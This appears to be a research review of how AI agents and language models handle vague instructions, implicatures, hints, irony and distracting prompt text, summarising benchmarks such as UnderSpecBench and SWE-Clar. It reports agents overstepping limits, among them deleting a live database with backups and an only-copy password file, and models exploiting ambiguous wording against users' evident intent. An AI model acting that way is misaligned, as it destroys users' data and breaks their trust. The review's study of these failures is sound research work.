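If a user tells an agent to "Delete the old branch" when the project has three old branches (separate lines of work on its code) and only the user knows which one they mean, the agent can't find the answer in the logs. Ji and colleagues study requests of this kind in UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of server and software maintenance tasks. They mention reports that in 2026 an agent working on a test version of a system made by the company PocketOS deleted the real database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

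Each family has 32 versions of the same instruction. They differ in how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how precisely the user identifies the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would be contained or would affect a shared system and be irreversible (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stay the same. A program compares the system before and after each run to identify what the agent changed.

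Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, using three models in total. Depending on the combination, the agent acted on the wrong target in 13.1% to 31.8% of runs and took a broader or more destructive action than necessary in 24.9% to 44.4%. A run can have both faults, and 27% to 46% had at least one. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. The next table also covers only those runs, averaged over the five combinations.

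| Instruction | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Excessive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest action | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Damage contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Damage widespread and irreversible | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Vague targets hurt performance far more than vague actions did, partly because of the design. If "the old one" fits several objects and only one counts as correct, an agent that picks one can be right only by luck. The mistake in such cases is to act at all. Agents acted in 36% to 81% of runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the combination, compared with 52% to 83% with fully named targets.

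The size of the possible damage made almost no difference to how often these agents acted, although an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread. The instruction had only two levels of danger, so stronger warnings might have had more effect.

Whether an agent asked a question depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after making a plan. These models are weaker than the best ones in TiGanEval. They also ran without anyone approving their actions, and in ordinary use a person might have stopped some of the mistakes.

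### Asking before building

Two benchmarks measure how much an agent gains from asking questions when the user does know the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client who has the complete requirements. It then builds the software without further help. The table shows how often two models delivered software that passed every test.

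| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The initial request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| Every requirement from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. Much of the remaining gap comes from questions the agents never asked. In the main test of nine models, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the time the models stopped asking. Some models also misunderstood answers they received. When the researchers later asked about requirements the client had fully explained, the models got 3% to 6% of them wrong.

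Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM's fell from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that these agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Asking along the way suited the human builders in Minecraft, but in a program, a wrong early assumption can affect many files before the agent discovers it.

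To study clarifying questions more closely, Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical detail, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 8.94% of the ambiguous problems and 89.02% once the researchers supplied the missing information. This is the gain from perfect clarification, not from GPT-4o's own questions. Vague terms caused the most trouble, perhaps because an instruction such as "clean up the data" looks more complete than one with no goal.

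The same study compared eleven coding agents in scripted conversations. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details in an average of 1.5 turns because it put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, asking about one gap and noticing the next only after the user replied. Aider-GPT5 took 1.6 turns, almost as few as GPT5-Coder, but recovered only 40%. A short conversation can therefore mean that the agent overlooked most of the missing details.

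The agents in both studies had instructions to ask for clarification, which models seldom do by default. The users in these studies could also answer every question, unlike the shop owner.

### Understanding without cooperating

An agent can also work out what a user wants and not provide it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while also complying with a user who asked for "some gold rings". A model would disobey by giving none and do what the user wanted by giving several. Giving exactly one stretches the meaning of "some" so that the model can appear to comply while keeping nearly everything.

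In a separate test, Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. All the larger models answered "more than one" every time. Yet Llama 3.1 70B gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the ambiguity. Neither gave more when it had 10,000 objects instead of 10, or when the objects were cheap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen 2.5 models usually gave more than one.

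Checking whether a model understood the user's intention separates exploiting a loophole from making a mistake. The smallest model in the study identified the intention only 34% of the time, so if it handed over one ring, it might have misunderstood the request. Misunderstanding doesn't explain Llama 3.1 70B's behavior. In one explanation, it wrote that "some" usually suggests a small number, then chose the smallest that would do. Choi and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The two tests also took place in separate conversations, so they don't prove that the model was considering the user's intention when it chose.

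They also don't show that the model had selfish aims. The instruction to keep the rings came from the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The model had to satisfy both the developer and the user, and it favored the developer. A shop that tells its assistant both to help customers and to minimize refunds creates the same conflict.

A second experiment used a card game in which a card counts if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", a scoring rule whose conditions can be grouped in two ways. Choi and colleagues told the models to maximize their points and swapped the rewards to see whether the models' interpretation would change accordingly. It did to some extent, and among the three commercial models Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the rule most, although it had been fairly generous with the rings.

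The check on understanding is weaker here. The models correctly answered that an opponent would want them to score fewer points, but this answer doesn't show which reading the rule's author intended. In a similar test about tax law, several of the largest models mostly answered that the government would prefer to collect less tax, so they may have seen no conflict to exploit.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had models search real regulations for loopholes, but finding a loophole on request is different from using one against a user. The control condition in TiGanEval gives some indirect evidence about newer models. When a developer told the newer models to ignore everything beyond the wording of an instruction, they served the user's purpose less well, even though they had no competing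 goal.

### Too little or too much

Reasoning about an instruction's purpose can restrain an agent as well as lead it to do more, so a literal reading is not always the more cautious one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and ".env.old", the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted ".env.old", and one run of Claude Code deleted all five files. The wording of a loose request to tidy up does not clearly protect a file whose name ends in "old". An agent that considered the file's contents and the purpose of the request would have reason to keep it, because a user who wants a tidy folder still needs their passwords.

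Stating limits explicitly also helps prevent unauthorized actions. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on paired scenarios, and it took unauthorized actions in none of the runs when the prompt specified what it was allowed to do, but in 17.1% when they removed that passage. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in 19.5% of its runs on harmless requests, but its scenarios were designed to provoke them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

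Training an agent on a benchmark that measures only one of the two risks could make the other worse. TiGanEval scores an agent on five requirements and doesn't penalize unrequested changes unless they break one of them, so an agent trained only on it might learn to overreach. UnderSpecBench penalizes any action beyond the intended one, so training only on that benchmark might teach an agent to leave obvious problems alone.

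A sensible compromise is to let the agent infer freely what the user wants but limit the actions it takes on those inferences. Reading the shop's logs is harmless, and a check for duplicate payments belongs in the module the owner requested. If the agent discovers that some customers have already paid twice, refunding them would probably serve the owner's purpose too. But the owner hasn't authorized it to move money, so it should report the problem and ask whether to refund them.

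The agent can also make its mistakes easier to undo. Moving a file to a folder where the user can restore it, instead of deleting it, lets the agent tolerate more doubt before it has to ask. If the doubt is small, it could then act first and tell the user what it assumed, as it would in a written answer.

The software around the model can enforce such limits. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which program ran it. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The study didn't measure how much useful work the agents completed, so we don't know how much help users lost in exchange for fewer unauthorized actions.

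## Do models understand weak words, hints and indirect requests as people do?

Suppose a programmer runs every test in a project ten times and tells a coding assistant, "Some of these tests are flaky," meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others although the code hasn't changed. Most listeners would conclude that not all of the tests are flaky. If they are right, the fault is probably in the individual tests, whereas if every test is flaky, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the test server.

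"Some of these tests are flaky" is still true when all of them are, so a listener needs two steps to reach "not all". First, "All of these tests are flaky" would have been just as short and more informative, so the programmer presumably doesn't believe it. Second, the programmer ran every test and would know if all were flaky, so they must believe that some are not. The second step fails if the programmer ran only ten of the 200 tests. The assistant should then leave open whether the rest are flaky too.

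"Or" works the same way, with "and" as the stronger alternative. "The report goes to Anna or Ben" usually implies that it won't go to both.

### More thinking, fewer implicatures

Kou and colleagues studied how longer reasoning affects these inferences. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often switch this off or limit it, so the researchers could compare the same model with more and less reasoning. They tested 40 open models and seven closed ones, which outsiders can use but not download. In the main test, a speaker says something like "Some boys play", and the model decides whether the speaker believes that not all boys play.

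Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. The table shows the change, in percentage points, between the least and the most thinking tested. The last column covers indirect yes-or-no answers, such as "I have to work" in reply to a party invitation.

| Model | Infers "not all" from "some" | Infers "not both" from "or" | Understands indirect answers |
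|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

Only DeepSeek's gain in the last column is statistically significant, but another set of indirect answers gave clearer results. In one item, someone who is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" replies that they have been bored at work. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this set by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested on it became significantly worse. So thinking weakens inferences that come with a logical word but often improves those that depend on the situation.

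The effect is not universal even for logical words. GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not about "some". Four open models became less literal, two of them mainly because thinking made them answer "yes" more often. The same bias could explain DeepSeek's result, since Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek only with yes-or-no questions. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more or less literal depended on how they worded the question.

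To check for this bias, the researchers gave 24 models three answers to choose from instead of only "yes" and "no". Thinking still made 21 of them more literal. But the new question, whether "Not all boys play" must be true if "Some boys play" is true, is close to a logic exercise, where the literal answer is correct, so the check introduces a different problem. The results for GPT-5 are more convincing. When the researchers deleted the speaker's sentence, more thinking made GPT-5 say "yes" more often. This tendency should have raised its score for "not all", but the score fell.

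### Where the reading changes

Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning at successive points and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and 1% by the end of its reasoning. In 67% of its runs, the model would have answered "not all" at some early point but finished with the literal answer.

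The 67% is a generous count because it includes any run in which at least one of up to eight early interruptions produced "not all", an answer an undecided model will sometimes give by chance. The early rise is also missing in Qwen3-32B, which became more literal as it reasoned. An interruption shows only what a model would answer if it stopped there, which may differ from the interpretation guiding its reasoning.

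In one sample transcript, a model judges a sentence by its literal truth even after identifying why many people would object to it. The question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The model reasons that all elephants are mammals and that "some" means at least one, so the sentence is true. It then considers whether the sentence is precise enough. The researchers cut the reasoning off just after "But wait, maybe the answer is No", and the model answered "yes".

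People may show the opposite pattern. In experiments cited by Kou and colleagues, adults who rejected this sentence took longer to respond, and people rejected it less often when they were hurried or had to hold something else in memory. This suggests that people need time to infer "not all", although other researchers dispute it. The comparison with models is loose, because a model's thinking is measured in tokens and a person's in seconds. Qwen3-8B also drew the inference more often with brief thinking than with none, and its rate fell below the no-thinking level only once it had more than about 500 tokens.

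Models and people differ more clearly in how they use what a speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of experts judged 24 of these and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and acceptable whenever the speaker hadn't. Most models hardly distinguished the two cases. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4 points between full and partial knowledge. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose answers differed by 84 points with brief thinking and 63 with longer thinking. Most of these models would therefore read "Some of these tests are flaky" in much the same way whether the programmer had run all the tests or only ten.

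Post-training can shift a model towards the literal reading even when it isn't thinking. The original version of OLMo-3 inferred "not all" in 76% of cases, but only 40% after training on examples of reasoning. Tülu 3's rate fell from 46% to 14% with training on preferences between answers. But a Qwen model's rate rose from 41% to 86% after training on another system's reasoning. Kou and colleagues suggest that models use their thinking time to check what strictly follows from the words. That would be useful in mathematics, but the training results show that learning to reason doesn't always make models do it.

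### When should a model read literally?

In a logic problem, the literal reading is the right one. "Some of the marbles are red" doesn't imply that some are not. The same holds for many instructions about code. "Let users delete a post if they are an admin or its author" should also cover an admin who wrote the post. A human programmer would read it this way too, because nobody would want to stop that person from deleting the post.

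In other tasks, the literal reading distorts what someone said. Suppose a client who has checked all the invoices writes, "Some of the invoices are wrong," and a manager asks an assistant what the client thinks. If the assistant answers, "At least some of the invoices are wrong, and possibly all of them," it reports a doubt that the client doesn't have.

A literal reading may do little harm in the case of the flaky tests. An assistant that can run the tests will soon find out how many are flaky, and considering that all of them might be could even help if the programmer has made a mistake. Kou and colleagues warn that an assistant may take "some of the tests failed" to mean that possibly all of them did, but they measured choices between fixed answers, not how an assistant debugs code.

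A literal reading can also make a model look better at accepting corrections. The researchers reran the cancellation test by Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. Thinking lowered its recognition of implicatures like "not all" from 100% to 65% and raised its recognition of cancellations from 46% to 94%. But a model that tends to read literally will pass more of the cancellation items even if it doesn't notice that the speaker has withdrawn anything.

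### Requests that look like statements

People rarely notice that requests such as "Can you fix this?" are literally questions, but sometimes people do mean this kind of wording as a question. Someone who types "Can you read handwriting?" before uploading anything may just want to know whether the model can do it. If they attach a scanned letter, they probably want a transcript.

A hint gives the listener less information about what the speaker wants. A student who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" is describing a state of mind, so the assistant has to infer that the student wants help, and that the help should be a first step rather than a finished essay.

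Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested whether models can tell a hint from a plain statement when the words are identical. They wrote 120 Korean remarks and gave each two contexts. For example, a husband says "It's nice outside" when his wife asks about the weather, and a wife says it to suggest going out when her husband has been lying on the sofa all day. Other remarks implied a promise or expressed a feeling. Models and 52 people chose from four descriptions of what the speaker was doing, including the one that would be right in the other context.

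| | Correct when the remark was a plain statement | Correct when it implied something more |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% | 36.7% |

Of the 12 models, all from 2023 or 2024, only Claude 3 Opus did better on implied meanings than on plain statements, as people did. GPT-4 and Mistral Large beat people on plain statements, but this doesn't necessarily show better understanding, because a model that always chose the literal reading would score 100% on plain statements and 0% on implied meanings.

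Koo and colleagues argue that models look for an implied meaning mainly when the literal one doesn't make sense. "It's nice outside" makes sense literally, so models tend to read it that way. "Cheolsu is a chef", said by a guest enjoying a meal Cheolsu cooked at home, is odd as a statement about his job, so models look for another meaning. The results fit this explanation. Mistral Large recognized 75% of the implied feelings but only 37.5% of the implied requests, many of which stated ordinary facts. People also found requests hardest, but the gap was smaller (90.8% for feelings and 72.5% for requests).

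However, the study didn't test the explanation separately. Many of the remarks expressing feelings used common Korean idioms, such as calling food "honey-flavored" to praise it. A model could have learned what these idioms mean from other texts without detecting anything wrong with their literal meaning.

The answer key is sometimes doubtful too. When a restaurant worker tells people in a queue "It's sold out", the intended answer is that the worker is suggesting they go elsewhere. All 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead. Both answers seem right, because the worker may well be telling people that the food has run out so that they will leave. When someone pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized a request.

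### Adding a picture

In conversation, people can often see the situation that makes a hint clear. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) paired 102 English and Korean remarks with generated pictures of the scene. Eight models chose which of four options matched what the speaker wanted. The table shows examples of the three levels of indirectness, with percentages averaged across all eight models.

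| Type of request | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Can you open the window? | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | I wish we had some fresh air. | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | The air feels stuffy. | 45% | 50% |

A strong hint mentions something related to the request, here fresh air, and takes one step of inference. A mild hint takes at least two steps, as the listener here has to work out that the speaker dislikes the stuffiness and then that opening the window would help.

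The averages include several small open models that did poorly. The two strongest models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, together recognized 93% of the conventional requests in English, all of the strong hints and 70% of the mild ones. In Korean, the figures were 100%, 86% and 75%. When models failed on hints, they mostly chose an option that treated the remark as a description of the situation, even if the picture showed a messy room or a troubled face. Koo and colleagues describe the same tendency to read remarks literally in much older models.

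When Kim and colleagues swapped the pictures at random, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 still chose the right answer in 65% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and language, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct pictures added only 7 to 13 points. The strongest models could therefore often find the answer from the remark and the four options alone, but an ordinary user's hint doesn't come with a list of options that includes the request spelled out.

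### Telling a model what the user implies

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied whether users would notice if a model handled hints better. They divided prompts into three classes by what the user mainly wants. In an information-seeking prompt, the user wants facts or an explanation. In a direction-seeking prompt, such as the one about the assignment, the user wants advice or next steps. In an expressive prompt, such as "I feel so relieved today", the user wants the assistant to acknowledge the feeling first.

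Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 prompts, ten for each class, and ran three experiments with them. In the first, 51 people read short definitions of the classes and sorted the prompts. Agreement was moderate, with two randomly chosen people giving a prompt the same label 61% of the time. For one prompt, the most popular label got only 43% of the votes.

Five older models sorted the same prompts. GPT-4o chose the most popular human label for 26 of the 30, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral 7B for 16, Llama 2 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for 10, which is what guessing would produce. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the majority on 87% of the prompts, while a typical participant probably did so on only about 72%. GPT-4 agreed with the majority less often than GPT-4o, but its scores more closely matched how people's votes were divided in all three classes.

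In the second experiment, 84 people rated responses from five models for relevance and quality, on scales from 1 to 5. Each model had answered every prompt with and without guidance about the prompt's class. For an expressive prompt, the model was told that the user was expressing emotions or attitudes and that it should engage with them. Each person rated 20 responses, one at a time, without seeing the alternative.

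| Type of prompt | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Direction-seeking | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expressive | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Overall, the guidance raised both ratings by about a quarter of a point. The differences between models were larger, with Llama 2, the weakest, rated about 1.2 points below average for quality. The guidance appears to help least with requests for information, but the differences between the three classes were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, perhaps it arises because answering the literal question already gives the user most of what they want.

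In the third experiment, 29 new participants each compared ten pairs of guided and unguided responses, and they preferred the guided one in 196 of 290 choices (67.6%). Hota and Jokinen chose the pairs from cases in which the earlier ratings differed by more than 2 points, so the result doesn't estimate how often users would prefer guided responses in general. The reported significance is also overstated, because the calculation treats 290 choices about only ten pairs as independent.

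Hota and Jokinen gave the model the correct class, so their experiments show the value of correct guidance but don't test whether the model can infer the class itself. A real assistant would have to identify the class first and would sometimes get it wrong. Repeating the experiments with the wrong class, or with neutral advice of the same length, would have shown how much of the gain came from identifying the user's intention.

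The unguided condition may also have been an unfair comparison. The opening instructions printed in the paper tell the model to consider the goal "specified below". If the unguided models received the same opening, their prompt referred to a goal that was missing. One unguided response begins with the word "Context" and describes the user's feelings in the third person instead of replying, which most users would dislike regardless of what they had implied.

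Hota and Jokinen wrote the prompts to fit the three classes, so they may be clearer than real ones. Several also contain an explicit request. One mentions plants that keep withering, then asks outright for help growing vegetables in a small yard. A model can answer that without picking up any hint. The study is therefore better evidence about the kind of response people like than about how models handle unspoken requests.

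### When the user means the opposite

Irony flouts the maxim of Quality. In an example from *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025), a teacher tells the principal that a new student is "really sharp" after the student has done badly in an entrance exam. Mistral-7B, a small model, assigned a 99% probability to the reading that the student is smart.

The basic Rational Speech Act model makes the same mistake, because it assigns zero probability to any meaning that the words don't literally fit. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues therefore add the speaker's possible strategies, such as speaking literally, exaggerating or being ironic. The listener interprets the words under each strategy and weights the results by how likely that strategy is:

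P(m | u, c) = Σᵣ P(m | u, c, r) × P(r | u, c)

Here m is the meaning, u the utterance, c the context and r the strategy. Suppose a user writes "Brilliant, just what I asked for" under a reply in the wrong language. If the user is either being ironic or sincere, and the chance of irony is 0.9, then the chance that the user is unhappy is also 0.9. On ironic remarks about the weather, the method closely matched people's interpretations. But the hard part is judging from the context how likely irony is, and the method works only if the listener can do that.

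This may be easier for models when the words are absurd. Koo and colleagues cite earlier work in which most models readily understood implicatures that came from a failure of Quality. "This one is really sharp" is harder because the sentence is plausible, and only the exam result shows that the teacher can't mean it. More thinking may help in such cases, since it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on figurative language by 10.7 points in tests by Kou and colleagues.

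In all of these tests, however, the model interprets a remark from a conversation it had no part in. When a user is sarcastic about the model's own reply, the model has to notice its mistake before it can recognize the irony. An experimenter could test this by placing "Brilliant, just what I asked for" after a correct reply and after one in the wrong language. A model that understands the remark should redo only the reply in the wrong language.

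## What do models make of irrelevant, repeated or oddly worded text in a prompt?

When a user writes "My son is seven. How do volcanoes work?", a good answer takes the boy's age into account, because people usually mention things for a reason. Sperber and Wilson call this expectation the presumption of relevance. According to *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), listeners also assume that a remark is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to make.

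The presumption that every detail is relevant misleads a reader when a detail has no purpose. For example, a problem might read, "A baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. Six of the morning rolls are slightly small. How many rolls does the baker make?" The answer is 70, but a reader who assumes that the six small rolls must matter may subtract them and get 64.

Children do something similar when they are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and are asked for the captain's age. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), 78% of first- and second-graders in the original 1980 study of this problem calculated an answer, such as 36. They may have known the answer was absurd but believed that school problems don't have to make sense. *Quelques conditions pour un bon départ en résolution de problèmes* (Hersant and Thomas, 2025) describes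 how pupils infer rules such as "use every number" from what they imagine their teacher expects. A teacher who gives two numbers and asks for a third normally does want a calculation, so the children's mistake is partly a reasonable guess about what the teacher wants.

Language models can overlook nonsensical wording in a prompt. One problem in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) describes two boys who have "30 square centimeters to walk to school". A model started adding up the distances, but with a different prompting method it pointed out that square centimeters measure area.

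### One extra sentence in a math problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school math problems that models could already solve and added one sentence to each that didn't change the answer. For example, they added "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" to a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets. They varied the sentence's topic, the person it mentioned and the size of its number.

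The tests used two early OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems that a prompting method solved in their original form, it still solved at most 18% no matter which sentence was added. This measure is strict, because one wrong answer on any version counts as failing the problem. If a model got each version right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass a problem with 40 versions only about 13% of the time. The models could do the arithmetic, since with the best method at least one of 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems.

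Accuracy improved when the prompt included the line "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", or a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence. The size of the added number made little difference. Sentences that shared words with the original problem had a different effect from sentences that didn't.

Some of the added sentences are strange enough to trouble a careful reader. In one problem, Jessica is 24 and Claire is 18, and according to the extra sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. That would make him 14 when Claire was born. *DIMSUM* (2025) objects that adding a brother's shoe size to a story makes the text awkward or even incoherent. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such sentences are too easy to spot. They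 prefer details that belong in the story, such as the number of slices in a medium pizza in a problem where Albert buys only large and small ones.

Models from 2025 handle distractors better, but some are still affected. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to math problems in Bangla. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from 2024, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models.

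*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly written solutions that contained unnecessary steps. Three stronger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) still answered 99% to 100% of the problems correctly. This is only indirect evidence that they would ignore the baker's six small rolls, because the extra text was in the solution and not in the problem.

### Presumption of relevance or plain interference?

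A model might subtract the six rolls because it presumes relevance, treating the number as something the writer wanted it to use. Alternatively, extra text might interfere with the model's calculations, whatever the content of that text.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) compared several kinds of text added to word problems, including a distracting clause that seemed to call for a calculation, a neutral description that used the same number, and neutral text with no number. The table shows how often two open models from 2024 solved the problems when they reasoned step by step.

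| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting, with the same number | 78.0% | 55.6% |

The meaning of a distractor matters much more than its length. Of the 17 points that Llama lost, about 1 came from the extra text, 4 from the presence of a number and 12 from what the clause suggested. Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern.

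Qu and Gomes also looked at where the error arises inside Llama by replacing the model's internal representation of a distracting problem with that of the neutral version. In the first 22 of the model's 80 layers, this worked as well as giving it the neutral problem. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. Other tests suggested that the model determines which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36, so the distractor seems to affect the choice of operations rather than the arithmetic.

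This is consistent with a presumption of relevance but doesn't establish it. In the school problems that models learn from, a clause like "six of them are small" may usually come before a subtraction, and a model could have learned that pattern without any expectation about the writer. Qu and Gomes also chose clauses that were plausible enough to distract, and didn't report how often those clauses mislead people.

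The clearest evidence for interference comes from plainly irrelevant sentences. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score for "Berlin" as the next word. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered this score by 1.1, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a word with an unchanged score to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich" did (2.6).

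Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention to it and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text, which mostly depends on other heads. This suggests that the models weren't simply mistaking the sentence about computers for evidence. However, these were older or mid-sized models trained only to predict text, and post-training may change how a model treats such sentences.

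Irrelevant text can affect how detailed a response is, as well as whether it is correct. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), image descriptions were much shorter and left out more of the scene when the request included irrelevant text.

Some findings fit both explanations. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small reasoning model paid far more attention to distractors when it answered wrongly. It might do this because it judged them relevant or because it failed to filter them out. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant text from the same field disturbed a model more than text from an entirely different field. This could be because text on the same subject is easier to take as relevant, or because it shares more vocabulary with the question and is therefore harder to filter out.

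### An experiment that separates them

An experimenter can separate the explanations by keeping the irrelevant text the same and changing the reader's reasons to think someone chose it. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) did this with people in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*. They told 44 German students that a man named Hans came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. A short description mentioned that he liked sailing and mathematical puzzles, which is weak evidence about his job.

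The students put the chance that Hans was an engineer at 76% on average when they believed a psychologist had written the description, and at 40% when they believed a computer had drawn the same sentences at random from psychologists' files. The makeup of the group alone would suggest 30%. The students apparently gave more weight to details they thought someone had selected.

The pattern reversed when the instructions presented the task as a statistics problem. The estimates were then 55% for a description by a researcher and 74% for a random selection, perhaps because random sampling sounds trustworthy in statistics. This second difference was not statistically significant, and each of the four groups had only 11 students. The computer's version also looked different because it was a printout with numbered sentences.

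The same design would work for the baker problem:

| Note before the problem | If the model presumes relevance | If the text merely interferes |
|---|---|---|
| "A teacher wrote this problem." | Many errors | Many errors |
| "Software inserted one random sentence into this problem." | Fewer errors | Many errors |
| A note of the same length about the font | Many errors | Many errors |

The second note doesn't identify the sentence, so the model still has to find it. But the note may prompt the model to check its work more carefully, which could reduce errors of either kind. The experimenter should therefore also test the note on problems that are hard for other reasons. If accuracy improves equally on those, the note has probably only encouraged checking.

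Shi and colleagues' instruction to ignore irrelevant information comes close to this test. It helped, which counts in favor of a presumption of relevance. *Lost with a Map* (2026) provides newer evidence from conversations in which a user replaces an earlier value, such as changing a table booking from four people to six. The paper measured how much the original value influenced the model's output. Averaged over eight models, its influence was 14.66 while the value was current and 6.31 once the user had replaced it, so the outdated value had less effect but still had some. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though these studies used different models and tasks and can't show how much each contributes.

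### Saying it twice

Repetition breaks the maxim of Quantity because the second statement adds no information. Between people, it often conveys emphasis or impatience. If a client tells a designer, "Keep it under 200 words. Under 200 words," the designer infers that the limit matters more than anything else in the message.

Redundant information does not always violate a maxim. VanderHoeven and colleagues point out that a speaker may repeat something both sides already know to make a new instruction clear. In "Put the red block on the green one you just placed," the listener knows where the green block is but needs the reminder to understand the instruction.

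Repeating a prompt can improve a model's answers, though not by adding emphasis. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the whole prompt twice in a single input, without letting them reason first. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%.

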